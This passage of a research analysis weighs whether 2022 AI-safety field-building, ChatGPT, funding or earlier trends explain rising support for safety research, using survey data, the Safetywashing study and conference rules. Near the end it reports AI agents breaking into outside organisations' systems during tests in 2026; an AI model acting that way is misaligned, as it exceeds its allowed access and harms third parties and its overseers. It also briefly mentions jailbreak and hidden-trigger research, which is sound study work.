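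The norm is also hard to reconcile with the hope that companies would adopt safety methods because they were cheap. Training models not to acquire more power than they need, for example, avoids capability gains but would limit what the models can do. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that such models might be less valuable, especially in war. Companies have more reason to adopt a method that improves both safety and capability.

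Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that there are many other important problems, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. The second point partly weakens their case, because if thousands of others are already advancing capabilities, one safety paper's side effects make little difference unless the safety community grows as large as Hendrycks wanted.

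### Half of the safety tests tracked capability

The norm is hard to follow if the field's standard safety tests mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested how far this was the case. The title is their term for presenting capability gains, such as those from training a larger model, as progress on safety.

The team used a three-step method for language models:

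1. It collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. It found the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This gave each model a single capability score and captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. It ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched (Spearman's correlation).

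On this scale 100% is perfect agreement, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from a capability test. The team treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
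|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
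| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests without doing any safety research.

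The choice of formula can also matter. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. They often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between good Brier scores and accuracy, but only 20.1% for another measure, root mean squared calibration error. The reason is that the Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error. If a model is right with probability p at a given level of confidence, the extra term is p(1 − p). Take two perfectly calibrated models, one always 90% confident and the other always 60% confident:

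- the first scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09;
- the second scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The first model looks much better calibrated, but it is only more accurate.

The high correlations in the study are more reliable than the borderline ones. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 80% is compatible with a true value between about 59% and 91%, while one of 40% is compatible with a true value between about 0% and 69%. These ranges are calculated as if the models were independent, but several came from the same developers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

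The team also had an interest in the results. Hendrycks had helped create several of the tests, including MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which got favorable results, and ETHICS, which did not. The WMDP result was predictable, because the team gave higher safety scores to models that knew less about dangerous subjects, and more capable models usually know more about every subject.

Researchers can still use a safety test that correlates highly with capability to compare two safety methods on the same model, which largely removes differences in capability. But Ren and colleagues reported that norms of controlling for capability had historically been weak. Early research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for it, and later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues also criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a measure of safety, although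 its creators had intended it as a comparison task and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

These individual cases don't show how many safety papers report both scores. But the team still recommended reporting each new safety test's correlation with capability, so the practice was probably not yet routine in 2024.

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, anomaly detection and trojans because these areas lacked well-established tests, so their results don't show that half of all safety research was really capability research. Interpretability alone made up about a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Much of the recent growth in safety papers was in research on attacking and testing language models, and the jailbreak tests had low correlations with capability. Authors may have been meeting the norm without thinking about it.

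The study suggests that safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and colleagues tend to accept anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. The 2022 efforts may have strengthened some of these incentives, because prizes and prestige for safety work also reward people who relabel other work as safety.

### Looking beyond the algorithm

The third request came from the same accident research as the idea of safety culture. In that research, the risk from a hazard depends on how severe it is, how exposed people are to it and how vulnerable they are. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by slowing down, choosing a safer road or wearing a seat belt. Accident researchers also examine the organisation around a machine, including whether the safety team has enough staff, whether operators have learned to ignore warnings because of frequent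 false alarms, and whether people skip precautions to meet deadlines.

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it simplistic to require every safety paper to prevent a specific failure. A better detector of unusual inputs, for example, may help mainly by making inspections cheaper.

This makes the request hard to test, because researchers can claim an indirect benefit for almost any paper. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* is about using AI to predict events. According to its sheet, the work could improve decisions, which would reduce the risk of conflict and so slow the use of AI in weapons. Each step is possible, but the paper's experiments can't test the whole chain. Changes in researchers' incentives and procedures, some of which conferences control, would be better evidence that the field had adopted the systems view.

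### The main conference rules came first

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact and reviewers to look for ethical problems. That year's conference included a workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, in which Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues linked the rules to growing concern about harmful research. Stuart Russell was one of the workshop's organisers, so people worried about advanced AI were already involved in this debate.

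NeurIPS's 2020 rules for broader impact statements required little of researchers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official instructions as sparse. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist question, and a version of that checklist was still in use in 2026.

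| Practice | First used | Who had to follow it | What reviewers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statement | 2020 | All authors | Checked whether it was adequate, but could not reject a paper for it alone |
| NeurIPS ethics review | 2020 | Authors of papers that reviewers flagged | Sent technically strong papers to ethics advisers |
| NeurIPS checklist | 2021 | All authors | Treated it as one factor in their evaluation (2025 wording) |
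| X-Risk Sheet | 2022 | Nobody | No set procedure |

None of these NeurIPS rules resulted from the 2022 efforts. Authors were already filling in the checklist in May 2021, four months before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared. The rules also cover different topics from the 2022 efforts. The checklist includes a question on whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and an author can answer yes without considering existential risk or side effects on capability.

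*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the statements from the first year and found that authors tended to discuss more benefits than harms. It suggested that authors had reasons to play down possible harms and little incentive to think deeply about them. Some authors did explore ethical problems in detail. The study warned against judging the rule on its first year alone, when authors had little guidance and few examples to follow.

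Authors take the checklist more seriously, at least as a formality, because NeurIPS rejects papers without it before review. According to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), authors should answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. They can do this without discussing any harm. *ModHiFi* (2025) answers "no" to the question on broader impacts because it is foundational research with no particular application. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, also answers "no", with a note that it discusses only benefits. *ARA* (2026), on automated checks of whether research is reproducible, answers "yes" and discusses how such tools might affect peer review. These three examples don't show how common each answer is.

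Ethics review had more visible effects on the few papers it reached. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), in 2020 NeurIPS sent its ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had picked out as troubling. It rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

### Whether these were good habits to ask for

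One early critic of the X-Risk Sheet compared it with the safety forms psychology students fill in before an experiment, recalling that most students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic pointed to the forecasting paper as an example. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions before deciding the work did little for alignment. The critic argued that researchers could find some far-fetched way in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, so widespread use of the sheet would increase safetywashing.

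Woodside, who then worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit the sheets but thought they could exploit vague claims more easily. Without a sheet, researchers could still tell funders that a forecasting paper was good for safety, and critics would have no written argument to challenge. He wanted sheets only from people who claimed to work on safety or applied for safety funding, and said he would be a bit worried if every conference included them.

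Many authors used their NeurIPS statements to list benefits, which supports the critic's view of compulsory forms. The frank answers in *The Expertise Problem* support Woodside's narrower proposal. But his argument relies on reviewers and funders challenging weak answers, and nobody was assigned to do that for the X-Risk Sheet. NeurIPS did assign that job to its ethics advisers, and fewer than half of the papers they examined were accepted unchanged.

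Asking researchers to measure capability gains was probably better than asking them to fill in the sheet. For several research areas, Ren and colleagues listed both plausible arguments that the work would improve safety and others that it would mostly improve capability. These arguments poorly predicted the correlations the team then measured between safety and capability scores. The sheet relies heavily on this kind of argument to explain how a paper improves safety more than capability. Capability gains are harder to explain away when a paper reports a capability score next to its safety score. It is also easier to check whether researchers adopted this practice. One could draw random samples of safety papers from before and after 2022 and count how many report both scores.

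## Field-building, ChatGPT or something else

Support for safety research rose mostly before the summer of 2022, forecasts of advanced AI changed sharply over the following year, and safety papers multiplied from 2024 onward. A single cause is very unlikely to have produced all three changes, because they happened at such different times.

The 2022 efforts may have changed researchers' attitudes, but so may ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the publicity around them. Concern may also have been growing since 2016 because of earlier field-building and earlier AI systems, or new money and jobs may have drawn people into safety research. These causes may also have combined. For example, field-building may have supplied the people and organisations that gathered signatures and produced papers in response to the shock of ChatGPT. These explanations lead to different predictions about when opinions should change,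 whose should change and which ones.

| Explanation | When | Who | What should change most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 efforts | From late 2022, and later as students publish | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and others whom the projects reached | Support for safety research, choice of topic | Support rose by one or two points in the next survey; safety papers multiplied, but mainly from 2024 |
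| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Soon after November 2022 | Researchers everywhere, especially those close to language models | Expected dates, worry about powerful AI | The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier; the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% |
| Earlier drift | Gradually from 2016, with no jump after 2022 | Most of the field | Support for safety research | Support rose by about 20 points by 2022 and a few more by 2024; expected dates had hardly moved before 2022 |
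| Money and jobs | A year or more after new grants or hiring | Grant holders, new staff, doctoral students | Choice of topic more than opinion | Papers jumped in 2024, before most of the new grants could have paid for them |
| Joint effect | After November 2022, fastest where safety groups already existed | People who already knew the arguments or the organisations | Public statements, choice of topic | CAIS published its Statement six months after ChatGPT, and papers jumped in 2024 |

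Dates alone cannot separate the 2022 efforts from ChatGPT, because anything that changed in 2023 or 2024 came after both.

### A rise that was nearly over by 2022

If support for safety research had kept rising at its pace from 2016 to 2022, it would have increased further even without field-builders or chatbots. One way to estimate the increase is to extrapolate the odds, which are the share of researchers who want more safety research divided by the share who do not. Unlike extending the share in a straight line, this method can never give an estimate above 100%.

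- The odds were 0.49 / 0.51 = 0.96 in 2016 and 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.13 in 2022.
- They therefore grew 2.2-fold in six years, or by about 14% a year.
- At that pace they would have reached 2.5 by October 2023, which is a share of about 71%.
- By December 2024 they would have reached 2.9, or about 74%.

AI Impacts found 70% and 72%. The drift alone would have produced slightly more support than this, so there is no sign of an additional effect from either ChatGPT or the 2022 efforts, though sampling error could hide a small one. The drift could also have stopped by 2022, in which case something else produced the last few percentage points of the increase.

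The rise may even have stopped by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found 68% support using a broader description of safety. If that figure is comparable, the rise happened before 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the best-known language model before ChatGPT. Language models would then be a poor explanation for the rise.

Earlier field-building is a better candidate, since it was already growing. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates of about $9 million in total spending on AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists alone in 2019. The two estimates used different methods, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Even ESPAI may have played a part, because the paper on its 2016 round was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts. Researchers who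 read that their colleagues gave extinction a 5% chance may have taken the subject more seriously.

Some of the same people were involved, too. Hendrycks said in February 2023 that he had started working on anomaly detection, his first safety topic, six years earlier. If the drift explains most of the rise in support, that counts against the 2022 projects but not against field-building in general.

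But AI also came to affect many more people between 2016 and 2022, and reading about biased hiring software or self-driving car crashes could have made researchers want more safety research. AI Impacts did not ask respondents for their reasons, so we can tell from the drift when most of the change happened, but not what caused it.

### Why ChatGPT changed forecasts more than priorities

Researchers' forecasts of advanced AI, by contrast, were not steadily moving earlier before 2022. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey had moved later. The date by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation also moved later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022. In the survey a year after that, it fell by 48 years to 2116. This abrupt reversal suggests that an event between the last two surveys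 changed the forecasts, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates.

Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. In 2022, researchers already expected most of these tasks within a few years, so the dates could not have moved earlier by decades. Still, researchers seem to have revised their general view of progress more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

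Respondents' views about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. In both years, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and the median probability that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10%.

Researchers came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner but did not become much keener on safety research. This is surprising, since one would expect a danger to seem more pressing as it gets closer. However, many respondents wanted more safety research for reasons such as misinformation and bias, which do not depend on when HLMI arrives. ChatGPT may also have made AI seem more manageable to some researchers, since it usually followed instructions and refused some harmful requests. That would fit the fall in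 the mean chance they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, although AI Impacts has no direct evidence for this explanation.

Support for more safety research was already high in 2022, which could hide a modest effect of ChatGPT on attitudes but not a large one. Only about a third of respondents did not already want more safety research, and they were probably the hardest to convince. Even so, a change in the odds as large as the one between 2016 and 2022 would have raised support to about 82%, and the survey was precise enough to detect that. Respondents who already wanted more safety research could also have moved from "more" to "much more", but only 34% chose "much more" in 2023. Answers to the extinction questions had even more room to rise, with a median of 5% on a scale that goes to 100%.

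Another possible reply is that ChatGPT's effect was delayed. The median for the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10% only in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT. Perhaps researchers quickly saw that AI was advancing faster but took longer to work out what this meant for risk. But opinion moved much less in 2024 than the doubled median suggests. A delay would also be just as plausible for the 2022 efforts, whose students needed time to enter the field. Another round of ESPAI in late 2025 would have been a good test, because a delayed effect should have kept growing.

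Changes in the sample could also have hidden a rise in support. About 27% of the people who started the 2022 survey did not finish it. Suppose, for illustration, that only 50% of them wanted more safety research, compared with 68% of those who finished. Support among everyone who started would then be 0.73 × 68 + 0.27 × 50 = 63%, and it would have grown by seven points by 2023, not two. But the dropouts could equally have been keener on safety than those who finished. Given this uncertainty, ChatGPT, the 2022 efforts or both could have had a moderate effect.

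### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Nearly every AI researcher heard about ChatGPT, but only some had any contact with the 2022 efforts. An evaluator could therefore estimate the efforts' effect by measuring how much opinion changed in a group they reached and subtracting the change in a similar group they did not reach, a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, support rose from 68% to 76% in the first group and from 68% to 72% in the second, ChatGPT and everything else that affected both groups would account for four points of the first group's rise, and the efforts might account for the other four.

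ESPAI almost allows this comparison. The workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge took place at NeurIPS, and Gates chose interviewees from NeurIPS and ICML. Authors who published only at AAAI or IJCAI probably had less contact with the projects. Yet in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had similar opinions to respondents from the other four venues. This is evidence against a large effect that spread through the NeurIPS community by prestige and example, but it doesn't rule out a small one. AI Impacts invited no one from the other venues in 2022, so nobody can compare how much each group changed.

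Other groups had even less contact with the projects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Generation Lab, a polling company, in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would lead and 17% were pessimistic. In ESPAI that year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. The questions differ, but ML authors do not look unusually pessimistic compared with computer scientists in general.

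Concern was also fairly common before either ChatGPT or the NeurIPS workshop. When Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people answered, so the figure may be too high or too low. But the 2022 efforts seem unlikely to have caused most of this concern, because they were much less active at NLP's own conferences than at NeurIPS, and a few early papers and interviews would have had to persuade about a third of the field.

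The general public offers another comparison, since the workshops at NeurIPS were not aimed at it. Portfolio cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. So pessimism can spread widely without field-building aimed at researchers. However, these figures come from a single year, so they cannot show whether public opinion changed when ChatGPT appeared.

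Portfolio also reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts collected by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated forecasting survey. Americans therefore appear gloomier about AI than experts, though they probably expect it to advance more slowly. This makes it less surprising that researchers' forecasts changed so much in 2023 while their support for safety research did not.

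Researchers at the leading companies might react most to new models, because they see them first. In the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025, researchers at those companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, which is consistent with this. But the companies may also hire people who already expect fast progress, and it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart without interviews from before ChatGPT.

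### New grants and jobs

Funding could have changed what researchers worked on without changing what they believed about AI risk. A professor who needs to pay doctoral students has a good reason to apply for a safety grant, whether or not she thinks AI could cause human extinction.

The clearest example of new public money is *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The programme offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million, and aimed to "create a community of researchers". Its topics included robustness to extreme events, monitoring for unusual behaviour and looking inside trained models, which are close to the topics of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money, so part of the programme was itself field-building.

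The safety programme's $10 million a year was little more than 1% of NSF's AI spending, which was over $800 million in the 2023 financial year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. NSF and its partners also announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes, whose aims included ethical and trustworthy AI.

NSF announced its first 11 safety awards, worth $10.9 million, at the end of October 2023. The ICLR 2024 submission deadline had already passed, and the ICML deadline was about three months away. The three leading conferences accepted around 195 more safety papers in 2024 than the earlier trend predicted. To account for all of them, each of the 11 projects would have needed to publish about 18 papers within months of starting. Most of the projects were about robots, vehicles, power grids or control systems, and only two of the published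 summaries mention generative AI or text generation, so a narrow count of safety papers would probably leave out much of this work.

Several other programmes started too late to explain the jump, though they may have helped to sustain the growth afterwards.

| Date | Programme | Amount | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–August 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million | Safety projects of many kinds |
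| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $10 million | Tests of advanced models |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's fast grants | $10 million | Academics, non-profits and students |
| March 2025 | Schmidt Sciences' safety programme | $10 million | 27 basic research projects |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* came closest to what Hendrycks had wanted, because the programme sought researchers with no experience of alignment. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and research costs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner, and a commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that his foundation provided at least half of the money. Another of his organisations, Schmidt Sciences, funded the 2025 programme described in *CS professors Daniel Kang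 and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* (Adams, 2025). The companies' AI Safety Fund later gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Philanthropic funding fell just as ChatGPT appeared. The FTX Future Fund had paid for several of the 2022 efforts, including $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, and had given AI Impacts $250,000 for its survey. The fund closed in November 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people had expected, though not all of that would have gone to AI safety.

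The collapse was a rough test of whether safety research depended mainly on philanthropic grants. If it did, research should have slowed in 2023 and 2024, but safety's share of conference papers grew faster than before. The test is far from conclusive, because other donors remained. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, including $4 million for CAIS that April, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Giving rose more steeply after the jump in papers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which directs money from large donors, gave over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

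Interest in safety careers had also grown before ChatGPT. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to people who want to move into AI safety. Bergal (2023), in *April 2023*, reported an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The monthly average nearly doubled in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT came out, and then rose by another 30%. The fund also supports work on other long-term risks, and the Future Fund's generosity in 2022 may have encouraged people to apply elsewhere too. But the pattern fits field-building better than a sudden rise caused by ChatGPT.

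Full-time jobs grew more steadily. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical safety work grew from the equivalent of about 300 full-time people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and that policy and other non-technical safety work grew from about 100 to 500. Technical jobs grew by about 26% a year, while one commenter thought that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40%.

The analysis also puts the start of rapid growth in technical jobs at about 2020, before both ChatGPT and the 2022 efforts. This date is unreliable because the analysis counts each organisation's current staff in every year since the organisation was founded. For example, it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in both 2010 and 2025. If an organisation started in 2020 but hired nearly everyone after ChatGPT, the analysis would still count all its current staff from 2020.

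These specialists cannot have written most of the new safety papers, since few of the papers had any visible link to a safety organisation.

The leading laboratories also recruited few safety researchers and sometimes lost them. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives rough estimates of 5 to 20 safety researchers each at DeepMind and OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. OpenAI set up its superalignment team in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

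Commercial money is harder to treat as a separate explanation. Companies that sell chatbots also pay for safety research, and many of those researchers publish. ChatGPT's success created much of the demand for this work. If ChatGPT created the jobs in which people wrote the papers, then it had its effect through those jobs.

### What field-building and ChatGPT may have done together

The NSF programme shows how field-building and ChatGPT could combine. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on the online forum LessWrong, the programme followed a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun in early 2022, well before ChatGPT. By the time NSF published the call, in February 2023, many people were talking about chatbots. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), an article on two of the first awards, begins with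 the spread of AI since ChatGPT. A reader could easily conclude that NSF had created the programme in response to ChatGPT.

The call also contained a rule much like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. NSF would not fund projects that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. One commenter pointed out that this was weaker than a ban on capability gains, because a project could still produce insights more useful for capabilities than for safety. Even so, field-builders' ideas seem to have influenced a public funder before the chatbot boom.

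The Statement on AI Risk has a similar history. CAIS already had staff, money and contacts when Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, and Krueger, who proposed the single sentence, had known Bengio for years. Fewer famous people would probably have signed without ChatGPT, but if CAIS hadn't existed, the same people might have written separate articles, signed something vaguer or done nothing together.

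Field-builders also had research problems ready. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) called his February talk "largely an invitation for people to take up further work". He suggested research on automated attacks on language models, hidden triggers and the detection of proxy gaming. Attacks on language models became one of the busiest areas of safety research over the next two years, but many researchers who had been attacking image classifiers would have moved on to chatbots anyway.

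People also moved between field-building and AI companies. Collin Burns, who had studied safety readings with Gates, contributed to OpenAI's announcement of its fast grants a year after ChatGPT's release. If such people were scarce, training a few in advance could have had a large effect once companies wanted to spend money on safety.

When two causes strengthen each other, it may be impossible to divide the credit between them. Suppose the conferences would have accepted these numbers of safety papers in four possible worlds. All the numbers are invented.

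| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Without field-building | 100 | 200 |
| With field-building | 130 | 400 |

Field-building alone adds 30 papers and ChatGPT alone adds 100, but together they add 300. Removing field-building from the world that has both would therefore eliminate 200 papers, while removing ChatGPT would eliminate 270. These losses total 470, more than the 300 papers the two causes added together. Someone could truthfully say that field-building was responsible for 30 papers or for 200, depending on which worlds they compared.

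The joint explanation fits the Statement and the growth in papers better than either cause alone, but it is the hardest to disprove, since almost any increase after 2022 would fit it. One testable prediction is that ChatGPT had more effect where field-builders had already been active. An evaluator could match universities that had a safety research group before November 2022 with similar universities that did not, then count how many researchers at each published their first safety paper afterwards. Such groups may have formed where interest was already growing, so the evaluator would also need to compare the universities' earlier trends.

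People close to the efforts had mixed views at the time. One commenter on the NSF announcement had been persuaded by the new grants, together with "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot whose strange and hostile replies had just made the news, that AI safety was almost an acceptable subject for most intellectuals. They thought that perhaps 60% of academic researchers might have heard of AI safety within a year. Another replied that it was already acceptable, and a third saw very little evidence of that. All of them may have underestimated ML researchers, since 97% of those whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 had at least heard of AI safety.

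Hendrycks himself worried that success would dilute the idea. In the same talk he said that "safety" had come to mean only self-driving cars, so some people had switched to "alignment". Companies then used that word for making models serve their business goals. He also warned that researchers could relabel much ordinary work as safety by calling accuracy truthfulness. Eight months later, several of NSF's first safety awards went to research on self-driving vehicles and other robots.

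### Opinions recorded after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who had dismissed loss of control as speculation now had real cases to consider.

Any survey since then measures the combined effect of these incidents and everything that came before. Suppose a researcher attended the NeurIPS workshop in 2022, gave extinction a 5% chance in 2024 and 20% in October 2026. The workshop may have helped her understand the incidents, but her estimate rose only after they happened. A colleague who never attended might have raised his estimate just as much. To credit the workshop, one would have to show that attendees reacted more strongly than similar people who did not attend.

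The Cybernews poll of October 2026 has no such comparison, and neither do the letters and resignations of that summer and autumn. So we cannot count them as results of the 2022 efforts, even where the people involved had taken part in those efforts.

Some groups were already seriously concerned before the incidents. In late 2025, experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed. Years of rapid progress in AI had already influenced these answers. Kestin and Soares similarly list the advance of AI since 2023 among the possible reasons why their Harvard audience's estimates were so much higher than those in ESPAI.

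AI Impacts published the 2024 round of ESPAI during the alarm about agents, but respondents had answered long before it. The incidents therefore did not influence their median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, which is the latest ESPAI figure that can be compared with 2022 without that influence.
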